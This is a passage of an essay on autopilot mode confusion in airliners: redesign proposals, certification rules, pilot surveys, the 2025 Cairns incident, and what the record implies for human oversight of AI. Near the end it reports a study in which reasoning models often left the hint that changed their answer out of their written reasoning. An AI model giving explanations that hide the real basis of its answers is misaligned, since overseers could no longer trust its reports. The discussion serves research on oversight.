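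The eye-tracking results do not establish the second part of that claim. A shorter look may mean the display is easier to read or the viewer took in less, the same ambiguity as in the 747-400 study. The participants also could not fly the aircraft, so the recordings could not show whether the borders would have led them to correct a mode sooner.

Another proposal replaced the mode labels with pictures. A drawing in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) shows a small aircraft with its nose down, the speed it will hold, and the altitude at which it will level off. A throttle symbol moves as the thrust setting changes between idle, climb and maximum. One picture shows both the current mode and the next, so the pilot does not have to combine several abbreviations.

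Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposed adding an "interpreter" display and leaving the existing instruments unchanged. Manufacturers or airlines could fit this extra screen to aircraft already in service. It shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Pilots may not be able to tell from a picture of the path why the automation did something, which was the third of Wiener's common questions.

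Mumaw reports some initial evaluation of the interpreter. He also took part in a simulator trial at NASA's Langley Research Center, described in *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020). The trial compared two additional displays with a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787. One display, called "Automation Does What?", showed the path, and the other showed how the crew had configured the automation. The comparison relied on guided discussion and pilots' comments, which can reveal a confusing symbol or a missing feature but do not show how often pilots would make mistakes.

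### Changing the controls and the logic

All these displays leave the autopilot's rules unchanged. In the earlier example of a climb to 9,000 feet, dialling in 6,000 during altitude capture cancels the capture, and the aircraft keeps climbing. A predicted path would show at once that the aircraft was not going to level off. The pilot would not need to know the rule or the altitude at which the capture had begun, but would have to look at the display. Removing the rule would also protect a pilot who did not look. But changing the logic also has risks. Rushby found that the first repair to his model of the MD-88 created another way to lose the capture.

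*The Integrated Mode Management Interface* describes a graphical interface that the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego, designed for NASA. It changed how pilots selected modes but kept the modes themselves. Hutchins based the design partly on problems he had seen while riding on airline flight decks. He noticed that the effect of a button often depended on a setting displayed elsewhere. Pressing the heading button, for example, turns the aircraft toward the heading marker, wherever the pilot last left it. In one simulator flight, the marker was behind the aircraft, so it did not appear on the map. When a controller asked for a turn and the crew pressed the button, the aircraft kept turning until they had moved the marker round to the front.

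With the new interface, the pilot would select heading mode by touching the marker on the map, or follow the programmed route by touching the next waypoint. Either action would require the pilot to find out where the aircraft will go before sending it there. NASA installed a working prototype in a simulator at Ames.

The interface still had to represent many modes. Hutchins counted seven roll modes, nine pitch modes and five autothrottle modes on the Boeing 747-400. In theory these allow 315 combinations, but only about 60 occur.

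Honeywell, which makes flight management systems (FMS), thought the functions themselves were the problem. Norris reported in FlightGlobal that the company proposed to rebuild the autopilot and FMS around actions and targets that match air traffic control instructions. Pilots could then enter a clearance much as they heard it, without translating it into modes. Honeywell was showing the idea to aircraft manufacturers but called it "just a concept, not even a prototype".

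In *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, NASA researchers Schutte, Goodrich and Williams describe a flight deck that removes two of the three ways pilots command an airliner. Only the stick and throttle can change the flight path. Knobs on a panel only set targets for altitude, heading and speed. The pilot flies toward a target, then pulls a trigger to let the automation take over. The automation seldom changes mode by itself. One exception is when the pilot stops responding. The automation then alerts air traffic control and flies to a suitable airport.

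This arrangement would remove the trap in altitude capture, because turning the altitude knob could not cancel anything. The stick also always moves to match the commands going to the control surfaces, so a pilot could feel what the automation was doing. But the pilot would have to fly by hand at important points. Schutte and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it keeps pilots involved and preserves the skills that Bainbridge expected them to lose. Unlike adding a screen, though, the change would require an airline to retrain its pilots in how to command the aircraft.

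### Why airliners kept the old interface

Mumaw argues that researchers have understood the interface's flaws for more than three decades and that a few redesigns removed or reduced confusion and errors. Yet the newest airliners have much the same interface as older ones. He blames economics, particularly the wish to keep common type ratings, avoid certification risk and limit training costs. A type rating is a pilot's qualification to fly a particular kind of aircraft. If two versions share one, an airline can move pilots between them with little extra training.

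Mumaw has both inside knowledge of this history and a stake in it. He and Boorman had proposed a new interface for Boeing in 2004, and with a third colleague they published a test of one in 2006. Boorman, Griffin and Gunn later received a patent, assigned to Boeing, on ways to control the autopilot and display information about it (*Apparatuses and methods for displaying autoflight information*, 2013). Boeing evidently had alternatives to consider, although a patent does not show that a design works.

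The 737 MAX supports the economic explanation. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly it without simulator training. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines if the training proved necessary. A new autopilot interface would have risked requiring that training. The agreement shows how much a manufacturer might pay to avoid a difference that pilots had to learn, though it does not prove that Boeing rejected a particular redesign for that reason.

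Safety is also an argument for keeping the present interface. Experienced pilots have learned to avoid many of its traps, and under stress they may fall back on old habits that are wrong for a new interface. An airline would also have to operate both interfaces for years while it replaced its aircraft. The pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed already had trouble with three versions of the FMS software, which differed much less than two ways of selecting modes would.

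The two explanations are hard to separate because the same change creates both the cost and the risk. The safety argument is strongest against changes that make a familiar action do something different. It is weaker against an additional display, since pilots could keep using the controls they know, but an airline would still have to pay for the equipment, its approval and some training.

New designs also spread slowly because airliners stay in service for decades, so most pilots continue to fly existing models long after a new one appears. Mumaw told the London symposium in 2000 that improvements would affect safety only if they went into aircraft already in production. He later proposed an interpreter that airlines could add to existing aircraft.

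According to Hutchins, many Boeing customers asked the company not to teach their crews VNAV, and United Airlines left it out of the course at its training centre. Southwest simplified the flight deck cheaply by putting metal covers over the VNAV and LNAV buttons on its 737s. The covers reduced the number of modes its pilots had to understand, but the airline lost the use of functions it had paid for. Leaving VNAV out of the course did not reduce that number, because the airlines expected pilots to learn it on passenger flights.

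### Certification rules

In 2006 the FAA replaced its 1964 autopilot rule with one covering the whole flight guidance system. The new rule, section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards, requires manufacturers to design the controls, indications and alerts to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing. Europe has a closely matching standard.

Other parts of the rule address hazards seen in the accidents. The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as happened at Nagoya. The rule also requires some means of avoiding speeds outside the normal range while the system is in use. This need not be automatic thrust, as EASA accepted when it commented on the 787.

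A second rule deals with crew error more generally. Europe adopted it first, and the FAA followed in 2013 with section 25.1302. The rule requires that equipment behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" to trained crews, where that behaviour matters to operations, and that pilots be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect. This comes close to requiring mode awareness, but the rule sets no measurable threshold, such as the share of pilots who must correctly predict a mode change. Manufacturers and certification officials have to judge what is predictable enough. *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2019) provides NASA guidance for such evaluations, with particular attention to what pilots notice and understand.

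New certification rules apply mainly to new designs, so the A320, the 777 and the earlier versions of the 737 could keep flying with interfaces that regulators had approved under older rules. It is also hard to judge the new rules by changes in the overall accident rate after 2006, because so many aircraft in service were older than the rules.

The MAX accidents led to more specific requirements. Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States, the FAA required Boeing to change MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly in response to one event. Pilots had to train for the changes in a simulator. The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. This should make it harder to leave regulators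 unaware of a function like MCAS, but it would not have helped the Asiana crew, because the FAA already knew how the 777's autothrottle behaved in HOLD.

The same law gave manufacturers two years to obtain approval for any new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which sorts alerts by urgency and helps pilots decide what to do first. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline. Boeing argued that giving them different alerts from the MAXs already in service would create a risk for pilots who flew both. In December 2022 Congress exempted the two versions, allowing them to keep the same older alerting system as the other MAXs, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX family.

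### Teaching pilots why and when

Boeing's short-term answer to mode confusion was better training. Mumaw said in 2000 that pilots were generally skilled with basic functions but seemed to learn a limited set of procedures, with no underlying model to help them reason about anything else. Courses concentrated on how to operate the automation, with little explanation of why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Pilots could not easily work this out in flight, where they had little feedback and no teacher.

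Boeing therefore began to write explanatory material for the 757 and 767. It linked three levels of explanation:

| Level | Example | What the material would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An early descent | The choices available, how to decide between them, and possible traps |
| Mode | Flight level change | Why the mode exists, how it works, when to use or avoid it, and how it can mislead |
| Concept | The VNAV descent path | The design principles behind the behaviour |

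The recommended lesson began with an operational problem on a desktop simulator that showed the controls and the vertical path. The pilot would choose a mode, set it up with guidance, discuss the general principle and apply it to another situation. This practice might prevent the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods had found.

Boeing wanted to give pilots a "simple but complete" mental model. That may have been impossible without changing the aircraft, since Vakil and Hansman found no single model that explained how existing autoflight systems behaved. A simple explanation of irregular rules has to omit some exceptions, and those may be the ones that surprise pilots. Boeing was writing material for airlines to use in their own courses, and in February 2000 it still had to test whether the material improved performance.

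AeroSafety World (2008) quotes an FAA-industry working group that saw "major improvements" in design, training and operations over the previous decade. The group added that incident reports indicated crews still had difficulty using the automation. Although such reports can establish that a problem persists, they don't measure how much worse it would have been without the new training.

In 2022 the FAA published guidance for airlines on managing the flight path. The guidance covers hand flying, monitoring and the use of automation together, which is closer to what Sarter and Woods had asked for than a course on which buttons to press. It is advisory, so its effect depends on what each airline teaches and how often pilots practise it. If Javaux's theory is right, a test at the end of a course would not show whether pilots will retain what they learned.

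## How often pilots are still surprised, 2013 to 2026

The surveys of 1989 and 1992 showed that automation surprised many pilots, but did not measure how often. Later researchers studied accident reports, observations of ordinary flights and new questionnaires to find out. Their results suggest that an airline pilot averages two or three surprises a year, and that most are harmless.

### The 2013 review

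Two joint FAA-industry bodies set up a group to update the FAA's 1996 review. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) had members from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities. Kathy Abbott again served as a co-chair, and Sarter and Woods took part. The group studied 26 accidents and 20 major incidents since the 1996 report, along with 734 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from 2001 to 2007. It also interviewed 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation, and obtained data from trained observers who had watched crews on 9,155 ordinary flights.

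Mode selection errors played a part in seven of the 26 accidents (27 percent), and hand-flying errors in more than 60 percent. A pilot can select the wrong mode while knowing which one is active. In 2004, for example, a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet crashed after its crew climbed in vertical speed mode to 41,000 feet, where the aircraft had dangerously little energy left. The crew could have read the mode label correctly without understanding how that mode would affect their speed at that height.

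The group chose these cases because they involved control of the flight path, so the 27 percent figure does not apply to accidents in general. It is even less useful for estimating the chance of a mode error on any one flight.

The observers' notes reflected everyday flying more closely. The group analysed more than 2,200 accounts of flights on which the crew's use of automation had been either outstanding or poor. How pilots used modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor ratings in the busy phases near the ground. Some crews became confused even after calling out and cross-checking the modes as their procedures required. Crews avoided confusion by working out beforehand what a mode would do and discussing it in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines admitted that they had emphasised mode awareness at the expense of managing the flight path.

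These findings support Sarter and Woods's view that mode awareness depends on anticipation, and suggest that the standard advice to call out every change is not enough. The group recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback in the long term.

Its first finding, however, was that pilots often reduce risk, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned and entered it in the FMS. Equipment malfunctioned on about 20 percent of ordinary flights, and crews usually dealt with it. Malfunctions occurred in more than half of the major incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents, which the group took as a sign that pilots had kept many malfunctions from becoming accidents. Investigators seldom record such successes, so a count of pilots' errors leaves out much of what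 pilots contribute to safety.

### Two surveys of airline pilots

In the Netherlands, 200 airline pilots answered a questionnaire about the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Hurts reported in *Automation surprise* that the pilots had about three such surprises a year on average, rarely with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker (2017) reported in *Models of Automation Surprise* that in 90 percent of the events the aircraft did not enter an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong altitude or an unsafe speed. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft. From these figures, de Boer and Dekker estimated that each pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

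Some surprises were very brief. One pilot described entering a new approach in the FMS while already flying another. In lateral navigation mode, the aircraft can then turn back toward the point where the new approach begins. The pilot understood why, but was still surprised for "a fraction of a second".

De Boer and Dekker also used the answers to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey had proposed that people come to trust automation too much while nothing goes wrong, so they pay less attention and lose track of the situation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field had proposed that people interpret what they see according to what they expect, until the mismatch becomes too large and they have to think again.

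| Question | Too much trust | Making sense of events | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change |
| How did the pilot discover it? | From an alert or the other pilot | By noticing the mismatch | 89% noticed it themselves |
| What caused it? | Overtrust or poor awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% cited a system malfunction |

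De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second explanation fits better on all three points. Their survey continues Dekker's earlier dispute with Parasuraman over complacency.

The questionnaire evidence on causes is weaker than the researchers suggest. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, they treated "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots did not understand the system. That may often be true, but a questionnaire cannot establish whether something had broken. They also report lack of knowledge at 19 percent and too much trust at 12 percent, but these figures may not be comparable. The 12 percent is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots listed, which would be 21 percent of the 180 events. If the 19 percent is a share of events, as the 63 percent must be, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. Pilots may also find it hard to recognise complacency in themselves.

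Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, put similar questions to 145 volunteers, but asked specifically about mode confusion. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 episodes in the previous year, with a margin of error of 0.40. A third reported none, and about half reported one to three. One pilot who had said that such confusion was rare reported more than 20.

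When asked which modes had confused or surprised them, the pilots named the three VNAV submodes in 61 percent of their answers. They named VNAV SPD most often. On a descent, an unexpected tailwind can make it impossible to stay near the planned path without flying too fast. VNAV then changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD, which controls the speed instead of following the path. This indirect mode change often comes when the crew are already busy. The result may not apply to airline pilots generally, because 81 percent of the respondents flew the Boeing 737.

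Most of the episodes did little harm. Eighty-one pilots said their latest one had not affected the flight, 40 had to correct their vertical path, and 12 had an unstable approach or a go-around. One pilot ticked "accident" but gave no details.

### Why the rate is hard to know

The Brazilian figure of two a year and the Dutch figure of three are not directly comparable, because the Dutch survey counted all automation surprises and the Brazilian one only mode confusion. Both surveys relied on pilots' memories and could count only events the pilots had noticed. In Brazil, 53 percent of pilots with more than 12,000 flying hours reported no confusion in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those with fewer than 4,000. The experienced pilots may have understood the modes better, or they may have forgotten or overlooked more episodes.

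For *Understanding Automation Surprise* (2015), Trippe and Mauro searched NASA's database of voluntary incident reports for 2012 and found 558 related to automation, of which 234 described a surprise. In 149 of these, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20 percent of cases, whereas controllers discovered none of the surprises in the Dutch survey. Pilots probably have more reason to file a report after a controller has pointed out a deviation, so such events may be overrepresented in the database.

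These reports are more useful for finding causes than for estimating a rate. Trippe and Mauro could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of them a pilot had made a mistake, and in 73 of these the pilot had been trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Fewer late changes of route or altitude might therefore prevent some surprises without changing the aircraft. But the database does not include flights where pilots handled such instructions correctly, so it cannot show how risky the instructions are.

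The rate of surprises also depends on whether it is measured per flight or per mode change. The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month. If they flew that often all year, three surprises a year would be about one every 110 flights. In the simulator study by Björklund and colleagues, the modes changed about 35 times per flight, which would make the rate about one surprise every 4,000 mode changes. This comparison is rough, because the two studies involved different pilots and aircraft, and not every surprise involves a mode.

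Nor can these studies show whether surprises have become rarer since the 1980s, because the early surveys did not ask how often they happened.

### Cairns, 2025

On the evening of 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines Embraer E190 took off from Cairns, Australia, with 94 people on board. High terrain partly surrounds the airport, so the crew had to turn left soon after takeoff and then follow a track of 030 degrees. The position of that track depended on where the turn began and how tight it was. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026), the flight management system appeared to fix the track too early and placed it too far out.

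The first officer flew a tighter turn by hand and reached 030 degrees, to the left of the computer's track. The flight director already indicated a right turn when the first officer engaged the autopilot in lateral navigation mode. The aircraft then turned right, toward high terrain, to join the computer's track. The captain noticed and told the first officer to turn left. Within twelve seconds of engaging the autopilot, the first officer had switched it to heading mode, and the aircraft turned back.

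This was an automation surprise, but nothing in the investigation suggests mode confusion. The crew had chosen lateral navigation, and the autopilot was following the computer's track, as it should in that mode. They did not expect the track to be where it was. The computer had made the same error on at least two earlier departures of the same aircraft, and those crews followed the flight director out to the wider track. A pilot might not have counted either flight as a surprise.

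The crew had forgotten to retract the landing gear, and the unexpected turn and some unrelated alerts kept them from noticing. The captain eventually saw that the gear was still down and retracted it at 243 knots, above the limit of 235. The aircraft was not damaged. Alliance had been flying E190s with two versions of the avionics software, and the newer version kept updating the track during the turn. After the incident, the airline upgraded the rest of its E190s.

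Another Alliance E190 had descended sharply close to terrain near Alice Springs in August 2023, which FlightGlobal attributes to the crew's mode confusion. A Saab 340 leaving Townsville had a problem more like the one at Cairns. It rolled left, away from its departure track, as soon as the first officer engaged the autopilot. The captain took over and flew by hand, according to the ATSB's *Saab 340’s deviation from planned SID flight path* (2026), which treats the event as a lesson in identifying data errors. Checking the active mode might not have revealed the problem at Cairns or Townsville, but a captain who knew the intended track could see that the aircraft was turning the wrong way.

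### Safer flying with occasional fatal surprises

There is good evidence that flying became much safer as automation spread. In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described the accident rate as the lowest ever. In 1998 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, one of the two bodies behind the group, had set out to cut the fatality rate of US commercial aviation by 80 percent. It reported a fall of 83 percent by 2007.

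Automation has helped make flying safer. Autopilots fly precisely and do not get tired, and terrain warnings have greatly reduced the risk of flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. When an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, its automatic protection against stalling helped the crew. But engines, simulators, procedures and teamwork between pilots also improved. Newer generations of aircraft benefited from many improvements at once, so even a lower accident rate for them would not show how much of the gain came from automatic flight modes.

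Automation can cause some accidents even if it prevents more. Most surprises happen when pilots have time to notice and correct them, and an accident usually requires other things to go wrong too, as they did at Amsterdam. The Dutch survey recorded only one case of damage among 180 events, which is too few to estimate reliably how often surprises cause damage. If that rate held for 1,000 pilots with three surprises a year each, they would have about 17 damaging events a year.

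Harmless outcomes can also weaken the habits that protect crews when the automation surprises them. The observers found that crews often failed to cross-check the automation properly, but this rarely caused problems because the equipment was so reliable. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to correct it through training. Similarly, 87 percent of unstable approaches ended in a landing within all normal limits, and crews abandoned only 3 percent.

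The working group warned that the low accident rate also made further safety changes hard for manufacturers and regulators to justify on cost. This may help explain why fewer and simpler modes remained a long-term recommendation.

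## What the flight-deck record implies for human authority over AI

Some researchers and lawmakers hope that people will keep authority over AI systems if they can read how those systems work. Airliner autopilots are a good test of this hope, because so much favoured the people in charge of them. The argument from the flight deck has four steps:

1. The logic was deterministic, and its designers had written it down.
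2. The users were licensed professionals who had trained on the equipment and whose own lives depended on it.
3. They still mispredicted what it would do, in surveys, in simulators and in fatal accidents.
4. A system can therefore be readable in principle and still escape its operator's control in practice.

The conclusion is modest, so a few clear cases are enough to support it. The stronger evidence comes from pilots who had the information they needed and still made mistakes. The crew at San Francisco could have worked out from the 777's documentation when the autothrottle would not protect the speed, but they had not put the information together. In the Boeing 747-400 simulator, nine pilots looked at a correct label for VNAV ALT and did not act on it. The Amsterdam and Lion Air 737 MAX accidents are weaker evidence because the crews' manuals left out the rules that mattered.

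Written rules, training, other instruments and a second pilot together kept the aircraft under control on almost every flight. The Dutch pilots reported about three surprises a year, nearly all of them harmless. No airline has flown with autopilots that pilots couldn't read, so the record cannot show how much readability contributed to keeping control.

### Whether learned systems must be harder to control

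Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so nobody has written their rules down. If trained pilots misjudged logic that engineers had specified line by line, operators might do even worse with logic that nobody specified.

Endsley (2023) gives several reasons to expect this in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, which extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to systems that learn. Machine learning leaves no distinct rules to inspect, and even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system responds to. Users have to build a mental model from experience, and the model is often wrong. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people's false beliefs about an AI system were highly resistant to correction. The system may also change after its users have learned how it behaves. Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, similarly expects that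 flight decks with learning systems could surprise pilots more than today's do, because the systems' outputs would be less certain.

These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not prove that learned systems must be worse. The longer argument depends on pilots having predicted the autopilot by reading its logic, but they mostly learned from practice what the aircraft usually did, and made mistakes when an exception came up. A learned system that behaved consistently could be easier to predict from practice than an autopilot with 289 written rules for changing its vertical mode.

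The more serious disadvantage of a learned system is that nobody may know its exceptions. On an airliner, an engineer could look up what cancels an altitude capture, an instructor could have pilots practise that case, and the manufacturer could remove the exception. The developers of a learned system may discover a similar exception only by testing the right case or by having an accident.

Learned systems may also have an advantage over conventional autopilots, which need the pilot to take over in situations their designers did not foresee. Xu suggests that a system trained on the records of many experienced pilots might cope with some of these situations, so crews would have fewer of the hardest ones to handle. But they would also get less practice at taking over. Xu cites a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, in which more automation improved routine performance and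 reduced workload but also reduced people's awareness of the situation and their manual skill.

Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" for the way people overseeing automation become less likely to notice a critical problem, and less able to take over, as the automation does more and becomes more reliable. Some of her 2023 claims about the limits of AI have dated quickly, including her view that chatbots only rephrase and recombine what they have been given. The conundrum has not dated in the same way, because it is a prediction that overseeing systems gets harder as they improve.

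People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports an analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent said the car's Autopilot made them more aware, while 45 percent said they had become more complacent. Sarter and Woods had suspected, on thinner evidence, that something similar was true of airline pilots.

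### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of building a model nobody understands and then adding a second model to explain it. The explanation must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the original, and the user does not know which cases those are.

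Rudin would rather build a model simple enough to read in the first place. She disputes the belief that this usually makes a model less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful items such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of a few rules based on age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well. A defendant or lawyer can check the list's result by hand and find a typing error in the data, but they can't do this with COMPAS because the company keeps the calculation secret.

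This case is stronger than the flight-deck record might suggest, because it does not depend on someone following the logic while the system runs. A defence lawyer has days to check a score, and the people who got the most out of written autopilot logic also had plenty of time. Rushby, for example, could model the logic and then test one repair after another. After Nagoya, investigators could identify the rule that had kept the autopilot engaged, and Airbus already had a software change that removed it. An investigator studying a learned system's mistake may find no single rule to remove, and retraining could alter behaviour that was previously sound.

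Automation that an analyst can understand may still be hard for its operator to understand. An analyst can work from a complete specification, choose which case to examine, and stop to think, while a pilot has a partial manual and a few labels and has to deal with whatever case comes up. People who study the logic at leisure can easily forget this. According to Woods and Sarter, reviewers of an accident tend to ask how the crew could have misunderstood something "so logical to us". Some designers defended their systems in almost the same words, saying that the equipment was effective and logical but that certain people did not understand it.

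Analysts can also understand a danger without removing it. Boeing knew about the 737's early thrust reduction before the Amsterdam accident, and regulators knew how the autothrottle behaved in HOLD before the San Francisco accident. These organisations had the chance to act because they could read the automation's logic, but their decisions depended on how likely they thought the problem was and who they expected to catch it.

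People also cannot learn from a system's rules whether its data is correct. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes automation that responds appropriately to the situation it has calculated when the real situation is different. Its examples are the two 737 MAX accidents. Pushing the nose down could have been the right response to a dangerously high angle of attack, but the sensor reading was false. A crew that knew the MCAS rules perfectly would still have had to find out that the sensor was wrong. This danger grows as designers give a system more power to act without making its activity easier to see.

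Most of the redesigns that helped pilots showed them what the automation was about to do. Vakil's side view, for example, had a line showing where the aircraft would go, and pilots could use it without studying the logic behind it. Endsley cites two large reviews of research in which this kind of transparency improved people's awareness and their trust in the system. She recommends that an AI system's display show what the system perceives, its goals and current mode, how well it is performing, and what it will do next. Wiener's pilots asked for much of this in the 1980s.

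### Experiments on catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether being able to read a model helps people notice when it is wrong. The 3,800 participants, recruited online, estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same price from the model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others did not, and the model used either all eight facts or only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Any difference in their answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

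The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for how odd it would be to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers exploited this by inventing a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added more than $1 million to the model's price. The table shows whether people who could see the formula moved further from the inflated price than people who could not.

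| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Smaller correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Participants did not have to guess the model's price first | Smaller correction |
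| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No clear difference |

Some participants in the first two experiments had no model. The fourth experiment also included an even smaller apartment with three bathrooms.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's price. But they did not follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates, and they were worse at correcting its mistake. An operator can therefore predict a system's output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. The studies of pilots concentrated on prediction, so they provide less evidence about noticing errors.

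Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message drew attention to the rooms. They had also suspected that guessing the model's price beforehand pulled people toward that price. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the fourth experiment made no such guess and the disadvantage still appeared when there was no message. People were worst at predicting the model when they saw the eight-fact formula, and did better even when the formula was completely hidden. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits the experience of pilots, who would have had little use for a full list of rules during a level-off.

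Knowing a formula may also affect a person's own judgement. In a trial run for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's estimate. Those who could see the two-fact formula made estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. A person's estimate is a weak check on the model's if both rest on the same formula. In the full experiment, the researchers collected everyone's estimates before mentioning the model.

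The participants were members of the public earning between $1 and $2.50, and a bad estimate cost them nothing. An experienced estate agent would probably have noticed the third bathroom. The researchers also tested only one kind of model on one task, so the result is a reason not to assume that visible logic helps people catch errors, but it doesn't measure how much visible logic hurts. The study also contains good evidence for Rudin's side. The researchers could invent an apartment that would fool the model because they had read its formula and seen how much bathrooms added to its price estimate.

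Experiments with language models suggest something similar. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a model's responses. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Apparently it helped to have a source they could check or a contradiction that made them suspicious. A fluent explanation without either could make a wrong answer more convincing.

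*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The apartment experiments probably involved mostly the weak kind, because the number of bedrooms was on the screen and a simple message was enough to help. A clearer display or a warning would help less with someone who had seen the evidence and trusted the model over it.

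It may also matter whether people give their own answer before they see a decision aid's. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that decision aids often replace a person's analysis when they are supposed to support it. The person then becomes a passive supervisor and may think and learn less. Asking for the person's answer first would keep them doing the analysis. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, but it changed several things at once, and its participants may have noticed the odd apartment simply because they saw it twice.

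### Time, change and explanations in words

Many people who oversee AI systems have more time to decide than the crew at San Francisco did. A doctor reading a scan or a programmer reviewing code may have minutes or hours. Endsley thinks explanations can help people build a mental model but are too slow for real-time decisions, where a clear live display is more useful. An argument drawn from pilots near the ground should therefore carry less weight for slower work.

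Extra time helps only if the person has some reason to use it. The pilots in the 747-400 simulator had part of a quiet cruise to discover that VNAV ALT would prevent their descent, but 16 of the 20 did not correct the problem. An official who must approve hundreds of automated decisions a day may also have only seconds for each one, even if none is urgent.

The contrast between fixed and learned behaviour is not a sharp one. A developer can freeze a trained model until the next release, though it remains hard to interpret. Flight-deck software also changed between versions, as the investigations of the Amsterdam and Cairns events found, but those changes came with a specification. An update to a learned system may alter its behaviour in ways that its developers cannot list, so Endsley recommends refresher training whenever its capabilities change.

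The biggest advantage AI systems have over flight-deck automation is language. A mode annunciator can show only a few letters, and a pilot cannot ask it why the aircraft has stopped climbing. A language model can answer that question, adjust the answer to what the person already knows, and take further questions. In principle, this could fill the gap that Woods and Sarter found in flight-deck feedback.

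However, the answer may not be a true account of what happened inside the system. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the answer to some of the questions, then looked at cases where a hint had evidently changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may no longer be typical, but the experiment showed that a plausible written explanation can omit the real reason for an answer.

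The annunciator, by contrast, was brief and often cryptic, but it was nearly always accurate about the mode, so a pilot who understood the label could usually rely on it. Researchers who wanted to test pilots with a false label had to plant one. Endsley adds that confident, fluent text removes cues people normally use to judge information, such as where it came from and how certain it is. An operator who receives explanations in words may therefore need a separate way to check them.

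### The disconnect switch

Pilots also had authority over the automation that did not depend on understanding it, because they could turn it off. A training manager told Woods and Sarter, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." The autopilot's disconnect button does the same thing in every mode, and afterwards the pilot flies the aircraft by hand.

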